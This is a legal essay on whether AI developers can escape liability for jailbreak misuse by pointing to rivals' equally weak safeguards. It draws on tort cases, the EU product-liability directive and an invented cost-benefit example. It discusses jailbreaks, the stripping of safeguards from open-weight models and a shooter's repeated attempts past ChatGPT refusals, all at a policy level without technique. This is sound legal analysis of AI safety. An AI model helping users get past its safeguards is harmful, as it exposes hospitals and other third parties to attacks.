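Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a flooring contractor in April 2005 when his left hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi table saw. His employer had bought the saw for $179. Osorio's lawsuit relied on SawStop, a device that senses contact with flesh, stops the blade at once and pulls it down into the saw. Stephen Gass had invented it in 1999 and shown it to Ryobi in 2000. No major power-tool manufacturer had adopted it.

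In *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (Torruella, 2011), a federal appeals court upheld a Massachusetts jury's $1.5 million award. The court wrote that under Massachusetts law, a plaintiff does not automatically lose just because nobody was using the alternative design at the time. It also rejected an outside group's argument that the best proof of feasibility is a product already on the market.

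The jurors heard hours of testimony about the device's disadvantages. Gass estimated that it would add less than $150 to the price, which could be an increase of more than 80% on a $179 saw. It would probably make the saw larger and heavier, and wet or pressure-treated wood could trigger the brake when no one had touched the blade. The two sides also disagreed about whether so small a saw could absorb the force of stopping the blade. The jurors could have decided that these disadvantages made it unreasonable to require the device. Torruella held only that they were entitled to decide otherwise, and juries in other table-saw cases have found for the manufacturer.

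A false trigger on wet wood is much like a classifier that blocks an honest programmer, and *Osorio* shows that such a drawback does not rule out a safer design. But Gass had a device he could demonstrate to manufacturers, so the case best supports a plaintiff who can point to a particular classifier that researchers had built and tested, even if no competitor had yet used it in a product.

Osorio also alleged that the manufacturers all left the device out because they shared an understanding that if one of them adopted it, the others would face greater liability for not doing so. The jury did not have to accept this to find the saw defective. If it was true, the identical designs were evidence of a shared legal strategy and did not show whether the device was worth having. AI developers could face the same temptation, since the first to adopt a strong safeguard gives plaintiffs a reasonable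 alternative design to cite against the others. Judges therefore have good reason to insist, as Kruger did, that rivals' choices be independent before jurors give them any weight.

Ryobi objected that Osorio was really attacking every cheap, portable saw. Courts have generally rejected this kind of claim, known as categorical liability, in which the plaintiff argues that a whole type of product is too dangerous to sell and offers no safer version. In an earlier case, the same appeals court rejected a claim that a cigarette maker was liable because cigarettes do more harm than good. Ryobi also cited decisions rejecting claims over a Volkswagen minibus and a light bullet-resistant vest, whose buyers had accepted less protection in return for space or freedom of movement. Torruella thought this case was different because Osorio had proposed an alternative and both sides had argued over its merits.

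The distinction would matter most for open-weight models. A plaintiff who argues that a developer should have removed certain dangerous knowledge before publishing the weights, and offers a tested method for doing so, is making an ordinary design claim. If the plaintiff instead argues that no one should publish weights because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, the developer can reply that this attacks the whole product category. A court might still consider publication careless, but it would be deciding whether open-weight models should exist.

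### The Pinto in criminal and civil courts

The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, was notorious for fuel-tank fires after rear-end collisions. Civil juries found against Ford. In 1980 Ford was also tried in Indiana for reckless homicide and acquitted. Its successful defence included comparisons with other small cars. A year later, in the civil case *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*, a California appeals court held that industry custom should not be considered in the risk-benefit test. The state's highest court later abandoned that blanket rule in *Kim*.

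The different requirements of proof help explain the different results. A prosecutor must prove recklessness beyond reasonable doubt, and a company has a good reply if it built its car much as others built theirs. In a civil design case, jurors can fully accept that reply and still find that a better-protected tank was worth its cost. If an AI developer faced both kinds of case over one jailbreak, the same evidence about its rivals could therefore be central to the criminal case and nearly useless in the civil one.

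### Whether a model is a product

These tests apply only if the court treats the AI system as a product. The uncertainty that van der Merwe and colleagues described in 2024 has narrowed a little. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. A federal trial judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The judge did not find that the app was defective, and the ruling does not bind other courts.

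The distinction between design and expression would matter in a jailbreak case. A developer might say that the harm came from information, which courts have been reluctant to call a product. The plaintiff would answer that the complaint concerns a classifier that failed, which is much closer to a missing blade guard than to a dangerous book. The plaintiff's view seems better where the model carried out an attack itself, but less clearly so where a criminal merely read the model's answer and acted on it.

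Most victims of misuse would also be strangers to the developer. *Barker* mentions bystanders as well as users, which would help them in California. Section 402A, as written, covers only physical harm to the user or consumer, or to that person's property. A hospital that lost its data because someone else misused a model would have to persuade a court to go beyond those words, regardless of rivals' safeguards.

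Even a court that accepted all this would have to choose a date for the comparison. Comment d refers to the safest design in use at the time of sale, and that time is easy to identify for a saw bought in a shop. A hosted model has no single moment of sale, because the developer can replace its classifier while customers are using the service. The sensible date is the date of the attack, since the developer could have changed the design at any time before then.

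## Deciding what is owed when no complete fix exists

The shared-weakness defence is strongest when a developer can say that no one could have built a safeguard that attackers couldn't get past. If so, a plaintiff who demands a jailbreak-proof model is asking for something that doesn't exist. But a developer that can't remove a risk can usually reduce it, so a US court can still consider which partial measures were worth taking and, more rarely, whether the model was worth releasing at all. The defence is even weaker in Europe, where the nearest equivalent covers only defects that no one could have discovered, and everyone in the industry knows about jailbreaks.

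### What an industry does and what it could do

In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's bass boat struck a partly submerged tree stump and threw him into the water. The motor kept running, the boat circled back towards the stump, and at some point the propeller killed him. His family sued the dealer, Boatland, arguing that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor if the driver falls out.

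The inventor George Horton began work on a kill switch in November 1972. A cord tied the driver to a device over the ignition key. The switch required no technical breakthrough, and racing boats had used homemade versions for 30 years. But Horton kept the idea private until he obtained a patent in 1974, and Boatland had sold Bailey's boat in March 1973. Several witnesses testified that nobody could buy a kill switch then. The jury did not find the boat defective.

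An appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought this testimony showed only how careful Boatland had been, which is irrelevant under strict liability. In *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980), the Texas Supreme Court restored the dealer's victory. Justice McGee distinguished custom from the state of the art, which he defined as the "technological environment" when the maker built the product. That includes scientific knowledge, cost and the practical difficulty of using an idea. He wrote that feasibility is "a relative, not an absolute, concept", so Boatland could show that kill switches were hard to obtain without proving that they were impossible. He added that such evidence helps a jury decide whether a design is defective but is not a defence in itself. The court would have faced "a different question" if Boatland had shown only that its boat complied with industry custom.

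Justice Campbell, dissenting, agreed that the state of the art differs from industry practice but thought the majority had confused the two. The boat's manufacturer, Willis Hudson, had testified that he could have made a kill switch himself and simply hadn't thought of it. No safety engineer had examined his boats. Campbell thought the shops had no switches in 1973 because manufacturers hadn't bothered to make any, and that a court that accepted this as a limit on feasibility would let manufacturers set their own standard.

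Campbell's argument is the better one for a company that designs its own products. A dealer can fit only the parts it can buy, but Hudson could have made the part. A leading AI developer is in Hudson's position because it builds its own classifiers, so it gains little by showing that no one sold a better classifier. It needs engineering evidence, such as which methods its researchers tried, how many attacks each stopped and why the best was impractical. A small firm that builds an app on another company's model is more like Boatland.

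### If no safer design exists

In *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*, Ausness calls the Wright brothers' first aeroplane a flying deathtrap. It had no brakes, landing gear or seats. Comparing it with a modern aircraft would be unfair, but selling tickets for it might still have been wrong. In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered a similar problem with a swimming pool.

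In May 1974, Gary O'Brien, 23, arrived uninvited at a New Jersey house and dived into an above-ground pool holding about three and a half feet of water. His hands slid apart on the vinyl bottom and his head struck it. His expert testified that wet vinyl is more than twice as slippery as the rubber latex that lines in-ground pools, but knew of no above-ground pool lined with anything but vinyl. The manufacturer's expert replied that a slippery bottom is safer in a shallow dive because the diver's hands glide forward and protect the head. The trial judge let jurors consider only whether the half-inch "DO NOT DIVE" warning was adequate. They found O'Brien 85% at fault, so he recovered nothing.

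The state's highest court ordered a new trial on the design, leaving a jury to decide whether the pool was defective. Justice Pollock wrote that a product can embody the state of the art and still fail the risk-utility test. Even if there was no other way to line such a pool, jurors might find that its dangers outweighed its usefulness. The manufacturer would then have to pay for the injuries, which might persuade it to stop selling the pool. Pollock thought courts should be more forgiving of a product that fills a critical need than of a luxury.

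Pollock also suggested that for a product that is needed but unavoidably unsafe, the case may depend on whether the warnings were adequate. This helps little with jailbreaks, because a developer can warn customers not to rely on a safeguard, but the warning won't reach a hospital that a criminal attacks.

Justice Schreiber objected that the majority had turned strict liability into absolute liability, meaning liability for a product with nothing wrong with it. He thought judges, if anyone, should decide whether to impose it, because a jury's verdict on a whole type of product sets no precedent and the next jury may disagree. O'Brien had offered no evidence of how many families used these pools or how many people they injured. Schreiber still supported a new trial, because testimony suggested that a more deeply embossed liner would have been less slippery. O'Brien therefore had some evidence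 of a safer design, and the majority's reasoning went further than his case required.

New Jersey's legislature rejected that reasoning in 1987. Its statute protects a manufacturer if there was no "practical and technically feasible alternative design" that would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing the product's function. Louisiana also bars a finding of defective design if no alternative existed. Other states create a presumption that the plaintiff can rebut. Colorado presumes that a product is not defective if it conformed to the state of the art, which its statute expressly distinguishes from industry standards. Kentucky's presumption also covers a product that met generally recognised and prevailing standards, so a manufacturer there may benefit just by doing what others did.

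A jailbreak weakness doesn't automatically meet New Jersey's test just because no one can fully fix it. The alternative need only have prevented the harm in the case. If a feasible classifier would have stopped half of all attacks, including the one that injured the plaintiff, the developer can't defend itself by pointing to the attacks the classifier would have missed.

The 1998 *Restatement* leaves limited room for claims when there is no safer design. Comment e suggests that a court might condemn a "manifestly unreasonable" design, one so dangerous and so nearly useless that no reasonable person who knew the facts would choose it. Its example, which Schreiber had also used, is a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets. A general-purpose AI model has too many legitimate uses to fit this category, though a model built and sold mainly to write malicious software might.

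### Why courts avoid judging whole categories

Henderson and Twerski, who later drafted that *Restatement*, had already made the main argument against *O'Brien* in *Closing the American Products Liability Frontier* (1991). They argued that courts can compare one design with another but can't competently decide whether society should have a product at all.

They distinguish the two tasks by how well the plaintiff's alternative would replace the original. If a cyclist says that slightly longer handlebars would have made a bicycle steadier, nearly every buyer would accept the change. If the cyclist says that it should have had three wheels, he is proposing a tricycle and is really objecting to the sale of a bicycle at all.

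The larger question has too many connected parts for a trial to settle. To judge small, cheap handguns as a class, a court would have to decide how small and how cheap, whether to count suicides, and what value to put on an owner's sense of security. Henderson and Twerski thought the question needed extended hearings before a legislature or agency, and they testified in several states for laws requiring a safer alternative.

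Their argument is convincing when a plaintiff challenges advanced AI models in general, because jurors would have to weigh cyberattacks against medical research, programming and everything else people do with the models. But a stricter classifier is closer to longer handlebars, since most customers would still have nearly the same product.

Restricting a single dangerous ability is harder to classify. A model that can't exploit software flaws may be a poor substitute for a security researcher who needs that ability, but most other customers would hardly notice the difference. If the developer already offered both versions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, a court could reasonably consider the restriction because it would be comparing two real products.

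Ramakrishnan proposes letting some victims reach a jury without identifying the precaution the developer should have taken. If a model's behavior was closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, a negligence claim could proceed without further evidence of carelessness. This might help victims when a jailbroken model broke into a network largely on its own. The developer could still argue to the jury that no reasonable precaution would have stopped the model.

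### The European defence

The European Union's 1985 directive on defective products included the development-risk defence. A producer could escape liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge was not enough to reveal the defect.

Britain's version referred to what "a producer of products of the same description" might be expected to discover. The European Commission sued, arguing that this would let a producer rely on its industry's usual precautions and would turn strict liability into negligence. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), because the Commission had not shown that British judges would misapply the directive.

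However, the court's account of the defence does not let a producer rely on industry practice or safety standards. The producer is presumed to have the most advanced knowledge in existence, provided only that the knowledge was accessible. The court's adviser had contrasted research in an international English-language journal with similar work that was harder to find, according to Mondaq's summary of a later English judgment on blood infected with hepatitis C. A published paper on a jailbreak would therefore count against a developer that had never read it, while a rival's secret test results probably would not.

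The hepatitis case also shows the difference between a defect no one can discover and one no one can fix. The blood suppliers knew that some donations carried the virus, although for part of the period they had no test to tell which. The English court held them liable because the defence does not protect a producer that knows about a risk but can't avoid it. By contrast, in a 1982 asbestos case, New Jersey's highest court held manufacturers liable even for hazards they could not have known about. According to New Jersey Courts, people saw that decision as going too far.

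The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive keeps the defence but also considers what was discoverable while the product remained under the manufacturer's control. A company that can still update its model has that control, so it may lose the defence if a technique becomes public after release. The company also cannot avoid liability by saying that the model was safe at launch if the defect comes from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

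A developer might argue that no one could have discovered the particular technique an attacker used. A court would then have to decide whether the defect was the model's vulnerability to that technique or its general weakness to jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic have said publicly that universal jailbreaks of their models probably exist, so they would struggle to argue that the general weakness was undiscoverable.

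Even so, the injured person first has to prove that the model was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The developer's argument has more force at this stage, since perhaps nobody is entitled to expect a safeguard that never fails. Under the directive, a product also isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's stronger classifier would be useful evidence but wouldn't prove a defect by itself.

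The directive covers only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. If an attacker destroyed a company's business records, the company would have to rely on another law. Member states can withdraw the development-risk defence by keeping existing rules or by adopting new ones for particular kinds of product. The defence may matter less in practice than in theory. In a study for the European Commission, the Italian research foundation Fondazione Rosselli described the use of the 1985 version as rather limited.

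### What a developer can do without a perfect safeguard

A developer that can't make its model jailbreak-proof can still make its classifiers stricter, at the price of blocking more honest requests.

The developer can also limit the riskiest abilities to verified users, who prove their identity and perhaps the nature of their work. Security professionals can then do things that the developer blocks for the public. But this shuts out students and independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them, and criminals can steal an approved account.

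Monitoring is most useful against a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps, because the developer may be able to close the account before the attack is complete. If a single answer is dangerous, a user who has received it will still have it after the account is closed.

Rapid repair limits how long each jailbreak works. To make repairs quickly, the developer needs a way for outsiders to report problems and staff ready to act on the reports.

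Finally, a developer can remove a capability, for example by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or withhold it from the public. A jailbreak can't release a capability the model doesn't have. Removal is especially important for open-weight models because users can discard the other protections, though a skilled user may be able to train the capability back in. Both options also take the capability away from legitimate users, so they can reduce the model's usefulness more than any other measure.

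A developer does not have to adopt every measure on this list. Which ones it must adopt depends on how much harm each would prevent and how much of a burden each would impose.

### A worked example

Suppose that criminals misusing a model would cause $400 million of harm in an average year (all figures here are invented). A stricter classifier would prevent $240 million of that harm and cost $90 million in engineering and lost business. Once the classifier was in place, verified access would prevent another $100 million and cost $150 million. The table applies the Hand formula to each measure, then repeats the calculation with every harm ten times as large.

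| | Expected harm of $400m a year | Expected harm of $4bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifier, costing $90m | Prevents $240m, so it is owed | Prevents $2.4bn, so it is owed |
| Verified access as well, costing $150m | Prevents $100m more, so it is not owed | Prevents $1bn more, so it is owed |
| Harm left after the measures that are owed | $160m | $600m |

The developer is obliged to use the classifier in both cases, even if none of its rivals has one. The $160 million of harm that the classifier still lets through doesn't excuse leaving it out. When the harm is ten times larger, the developer is also obliged to verify who gets access, although the measure hasn't changed. A more capable model may therefore need safeguards that would be excessive on a weaker one.

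The court has to consider each measure separately. At the lower level of harm, the two measures together cost $240 million and prevent $340 million in harm, so a plaintiff could argue that both are worth requiring. But the classifier provides all of the net gain, and adding verified access reduces it by $50 million. A developer could mislead the court in the opposite way, by combining a cheap, effective measure with a very expensive one and arguing that the package is unaffordable.

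At the higher level, $600 million of harm a year remains after both measures. Withholding the capability would prevent that harm but would also deprive honest users of the benefits. The developer is obligated to withhold it only if those benefits, minus the cost of the two safeguards, are worth less than $600 million a year. If they are worth $2 billion, releasing the model is reasonable even though the developer knows some people will misuse it.

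### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody can estimate the harm from misuse as precisely as the example implies. If each measure always prevents the same share of harm, the classifier is worth its cost if expected harm exceeds $150 million a year, while the threshold for verified access is $600 million. If credible estimates range from $200 million to $1 billion, the developer should adopt the classifier whichever estimate is right, but reasonable people could disagree about verified access. A court can often reach a sound decision from a range like this without settling on a single figure.

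Averages are less useful for catastrophes. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster adds $1 billion to expected annual harm. But a company with $50 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so its expected loss is only $50 million. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, liability can't give a company enough financial reason to prevent harm greater than its resources. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses. The calculation may therefore correctly show that a developer owes a precaution even when the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make the developer take it. Society might also reasonably spend more than the average loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from.

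The example also omits the cost to defenders. The classifier's $90 million cost includes the developer's engineering and lost business, but not the attacks that succeed elsewhere because the classifier stopped a security researcher from finding a flaw. If those attacks cost more than $150 million a year, the classifier does more harm than good. Verified access might then be worth adding even at the lower level of harm, because it would let trusted researchers resume their work. At that level, its benefit is $50 million less than its cost if the court counts only the attacks it prevents, so the developer would owe it if it also restored defensive work worth more than $50 million a year.

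## Criminal misuse and the claim that another model would have served

A developer that failed to take a precaution it owed can still argue that it didn't cause the harm. It can blame the criminal who misused the model, or claim that the criminal would have done the same with a rival's model. US courts usually reject the first argument when the precaution was meant to stop that kind of crime. The second argument is stronger, but it depends on evidence about the particular attacker. Proof that every developer shares the weakness can also make other companies liable instead of excusing the first.

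### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a tank car derailed and gasoline ran into a Louisville street. A man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if Duerr had only been careless, but not if he had started the fire on purpose, because the railroad did not have to anticipate a crime. The same court abandoned that general rule in *Britton v. Wooten* (1991), a case about a fire, possibly arson, in rubbish that a grocer had piled against a building.

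Most courts now follow a rule like section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. If someone's conduct was careless partly because it made a crime likely, the crime does not relieve that person of liability. A hotel that fails to repair the broken lock on a guest's door can't use the burglar's crime as a defense, because the lock was there to keep burglars out. A developer installs misuse safeguards because it expects criminals to try the model, so it can hardly call a criminal's jailbreak unforeseeable.

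This reasoning helps a victim only if the developer owed the victim a duty of care, which OpenAI disputes in several pending cases. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured dozens in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. In September, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss their lawsuits.

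A less redacted version of OpenAI's argument became public on 7 December. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI denies having the special duty to warn that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens a particular person. The company had banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Its employees discussed calling the police but decided against it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a separate case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

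Whether a developer should have warned someone depends heavily on what it knew about the particular user. That knowledge matters less to a claim about weak safeguards, because a developer can foresee that some users will be criminals without knowing which ones. But if courts decide that developers owe no duty to people their users attack, many jailbreak cases will end before anyone compares one company's safeguards with another's.

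Both the criminal who misuses a model and the model's developer can be responsible for the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes criminal offences for users who knowingly bypass a model's guardrails and strict liability for developers whose systems harm the public.

### Whether only a sophisticated jailbreak should relieve the developer

One possible compromise would excuse the developer only if the criminal used a sophisticated jailbreak. The developer would be responsible if anyone could get dangerous help by asking twice, but not if a team of experts needed weeks to bypass the safeguards.

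The best support for this in the case law is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a 17-year-old worker's hand was crushed when he reached through it. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer might have foreseen the change, because it had sold the machine with a working gate and did not have to design a gate that nobody could bypass.

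The comparison with a hosted model is weak, because Reed-Prentice had no control over the machine after selling it, whereas an AI developer handles every request and can change its safeguards at any time. The gate was also meant to prevent accidents, while a classifier is meant to resist people who are trying to get past it. *Robinson* fits open-weight models better, since users can remove the safeguards on their own computers. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a case about a forklift with a detachable overhead guard, New York's highest court made an exception for products that manufacturers deliberately design to work without the safety feature. A plaintiff could argue that a model whose safeguards any user can delete falls under that exception.

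Sophistication is also a poor test because the person who finds a jailbreak may not be the one who uses it. An expert may take weeks to find a technique that a criminal can copy in minutes once someone publishes it. The difficulty of finding the technique does not excuse a developer that knew it had been published and did nothing.

The difficulty of a bypass still matters to whether the developer was careless, since a safeguard that only experts can defeat may have been good enough. It can also affect causation, because someone who can find a difficult jailbreak may have been able to carry out the attack without AI. A court can consider both points without treating every sophisticated jailbreak as a superseding cause. If cheap monitoring would have caught the attacker after the jailbreak succeeded, the developer should be answerable for omitting it, even if the jailbreak was sophisticated.

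### Cars without immobilisers

Several lawsuits over security flaws in cars and computer chips show how courts treat weaknesses that are common to an industry and those that are not. Many Hyundai and Kia cars had a flaw that was not common to the industry. Millions of the two companies' US cars from model years 2011 to 2022 lacked an immobiliser, which stops an engine from starting unless it detects the right key. Among 2015 models, immobilisers were standard on 96% of other makers' vehicles but only 26% of Hyundais and Kias, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers. Thefts rose sharply after videos showing how to steal the cars spread online. By February 2023, US safety regulators had linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

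Car owners, insurers and cities all sued. The companies agreed to settle the owners' claims for about $200 million. The cities' cases are more like jailbreak cases because the cities had not bought the cars. They sought compensation for the cost of policing thefts and dealing with dangerous driving. The companies blamed the thieves, but in November 2023 James Selna, a federal district judge in California, allowed the main negligence and public nuisance claims to proceed. He found that the cities had plausibly alleged that the thefts were a foreseeable result of leaving out immobilisers.

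This ruling decided only whether the cities had alleged enough to continue, so it did not establish that the companies were negligent. But departing from common practice plainly hurt the companies. Other carmakers' use of immobilisers was evidence that they were practical and affordable, and the lack of them in these cars explained why thieves chose them. No US federal rule required immobilisers, but Canada had required them since 2007, so both companies already knew how to fit them. In December 2025 they settled with 35 states and agreed to put immobilisers in all their future US cars.

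A developer whose model is much easier to jailbreak than its rivals' is in a similar position. Criminals who compare models will tend to choose the most vulnerable one, so the developer's model may be used in attacks that would have been harder to carry out with another. The developer would also struggle to argue that those criminals would have done as well with a rival's model.

### Hackable cars and flawed processors

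In *Cahen v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2015), car owners sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors, alleging that hackers could take control of their cars' computers. William Orrick, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case because the owners had not shown an injury that gave them the right to sue. They did not claim that a criminal had hacked any of their cars, and the judge found the risk of future hacking too speculative. They also said they had overpaid, but offered no evidence, such as falling resale prices, that the flaw had reduced their cars' value. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in 2017.

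The weakness the carmakers shared at most made the drivers' injury harder to prove, and it was not why the makers won. If every car on the market can be hacked, there may be no secure car whose higher price would show how much drivers overpaid for the others. Drivers had the same difficulty proving injury in *Flynn v. FCA US* (2022), even though that case concerned a flaw in one company's vehicles. Researchers had remotely taken control of a Jeep on a highway, and the company had recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit still held that the drivers could not sue, because they had not supported their claim of overpayment with evidence.

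The Intel litigation began after researchers disclosed two flaws, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. Both could let a program read data that the processor should have kept from it. Spectre affected chips from Intel and its rival AMD, and designs by Arm, which most phones use. Meltdown affected most recent Intel chips but not AMD's. Buyers complained that Intel had sold them insecure processors and that the repairs slowed their computers.

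Judge Michael Simon of the federal district court in Oregon dismissed the buyers' case in 2022, after they had rewritten their complaint more than once. They struggled mainly to show that Intel had wrongly concealed the flaws. Researchers did not report the flaws to Intel until mid-2017, after many of the buyers had bought their computers. Once Intel knew, it had a legitimate reason to stay quiet while it prepared fixes, since an early announcement would also have informed hackers. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, as it had in 2020 with a similar case against AMD over Spectre, *Hauck v. Advanced Micro Devices*.

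Neither *Cahen* nor the Intel litigation is good authority for excusing a shared weakness, because in both, customers sued over a flaw before any criminal had used it against them. Customers who complained only that an AI company's model was easy to jailbreak would face the same obstacles. If a criminal destroys a hospital's records, the hospital's injury is obvious, but negligence law often denies recovery for purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax that limit when a model causes financial or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

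### Two fires and the but-for test

A careless act normally counts as a cause of harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test. It usually works well, but it fails when two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. If two campers each start a fire and the fires together burn down a cabin, each camper can truthfully say that the cabin would have burned anyway, so under the test neither caused the loss.

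The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected that result in *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927). Sparks from a locomotive started a fire northeast of Kingston's property, and another fire of unknown origin approached from the northwest. The fires joined about 940 feet north of the property and destroyed his logs and timber, though either fire alone would have destroyed them. The court held the railroad liable for the entire loss, reasoning that otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other and leave an innocent owner with nothing.

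The court limited this rule. The railroad could have escaped liability by proving that the other fire had a natural cause, or that it was so much larger that it engulfed the railroad's fire. The court thought a human cause more likely and put the burden of proof on the railroad. Section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* now states a broader rule. If each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause, even if one of the others was innocent.

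The rule would apply to AI if a criminal jailbroke two companies' models, had each write a complete attack, and launched both at once. If either attack alone would have wiped a hospital's records, neither company could avoid liability by blaming the other. If the criminal needed one model to find a flaw and the other to exploit it, the ordinary but-for test would be enough, since the attack would have failed if either model had been missing. A few of Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1 combined two models this way.

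### A rival model that nobody used

Most developers who make the substitution argument will have a different situation in mind, in which the criminal used only their model and a rival's model was merely available. Unlike the second fire in Kingston, the rival's model contributed nothing to the harm. Section 27 therefore does not apply, and a court has to decide what would have happened if the developer had taken proper care.

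Under a strict but-for test, the developer wins if the criminal would probably have succeeded with the other model. But courts don't always apply the test so strictly. If a gunman kills someone moments before a second gunman would have fired, no court would acquit the first on the ground that the victim was about to die anyway, because the first gunman's bullet caused the death. A plaintiff could similarly argue that the defendant's model wrote the code that wiped the records. The developer would reply that its only wrong was to leave out a safeguard, and that this omission caused the harm only if the safeguard would have prevented it. Courts have not settled which argument should prevail for AI.

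A danger that was already unfolding can also reduce the damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a New Hampshire bridge, grabbed a power company's live wire and died. The state's highest court said that if the fall would have killed him anyway, the company owed damages only for the moments of life he had lost. A developer might cite the case to argue that it should pay only for a month's disruption if the attacker would have succeeded with another model a month later. The situations differ because the boy was already falling when he touched the wire, while a criminal who could use other models has not yet begun an attack with any of them.

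Even under the strict test, "the attacker could have used another model" isn't the same as "the attacker would probably have succeeded with it". Suppose that a criminal who met a refusal would have had an 80% chance of trying a rival's model, a 60% chance of then getting past its safeguards, and a 75% chance of finding it capable enough for the attack. The chance of success is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.36

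There is then a 64% chance that a proper safeguard would have prevented the harm, so the plaintiff can win a civil case. But if the alternative was an open-weight model with its safeguards already removed, the chance of getting past them rises from 60% to 100%, and the criminal's overall chance of success rises to 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that the developer's safeguard would have prevented the harm, so the developer probably wins. The argument is therefore strongest when a capable open-weight model was available and weakest when the defendant's model could do things that no other model could.

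These figures are invented, but a court would need evidence for each of them. Anthropic's June tests of less capable models are evidence about capability, not about what a particular criminal would have done after a refusal. A court has to decide about that one criminal, so it can't average over all attackers as regulators can when they estimate marginal risk.

The Tumbler Ridge records contain some unusually direct evidence of this kind. After a series of safety-minded replies, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the new version of ChatGPT and would use other AI tools. OpenAI told the court that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, IT之家 reported. OpenAI was responding to a claim that an update in autumn 2025 had made violent material easier to get, not arguing that another model would have served her equally well. Her messages support the idea that some users frustrated by one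 model will look for another, but they don't establish that any other model helped her or that such help affected the attack. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times, so she did not give up after the first refusal.

If courts accepted the substitution argument too easily, a victim could recover from none of the developers, which is the problem *Kingston* solved. A court could avoid this by making the developer prove that the criminal would have succeeded elsewhere, much as the Wisconsin court made the railroad prove where the other fire came from. This would extend *Kingston* to causes that never operated, but the extension would be sensible if the developer holds the relevant logs and test results.

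### When a shared weakness spreads liability

Proof that a whole industry made the same mistake can help a victim who doesn't know which company's product harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye, but he could not prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show that the shot was not his.

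*Hall v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co.* (1972) applied similar thinking to an industry. Blasting caps, small devices that set off explosives, had injured children across the country, and in many cases the explosion had destroyed any evidence of who made the cap. The families sued the six companies that made nearly all the blasting caps in the United States, along with their trade association. They alleged that the companies had jointly considered and rejected putting warnings on individual caps.

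Judge Jack Weinstein, of the federal district court in Brooklyn, refused to dismiss the case, though he did not find the companies liable. He reasoned that companies that jointly controlled a risk through a trade association could be jointly liable for it. If the families could show that one of the six had probably made a cap, each company would have to prove that it had not made it. Weinstein warned that a rule fair to "an industry of five or ten producers" might be quite unreasonable for one with countless small firms.

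That warning mattered in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell blamed it for her cancer. About 200 companies had made DES, and after so many years she could not tell which had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court thought *Summers* and *Hall* did not fit a case with so many manufacturers, so it created market-share liability. If a plaintiff sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market, each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

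If a victim with $10 million in losses sues three companies with 40%, 30% and 10% of a market, they owe $4 million, $3 million and $1 million. The remaining $2 million goes unpaid because the California Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) that each company pays only its own share.

Many states have refused to adopt market-share liability, and it suits only products that are practically interchangeable. DES tablets followed the same formula, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the harm it had probably done. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handguns used in crimes, because guns are not identical and the manufacturers had not all marketed them in the same way. It also held that the manufacturers did not owe the duty the victims claimed, so the victims would have lost even if they had identified each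 gun.

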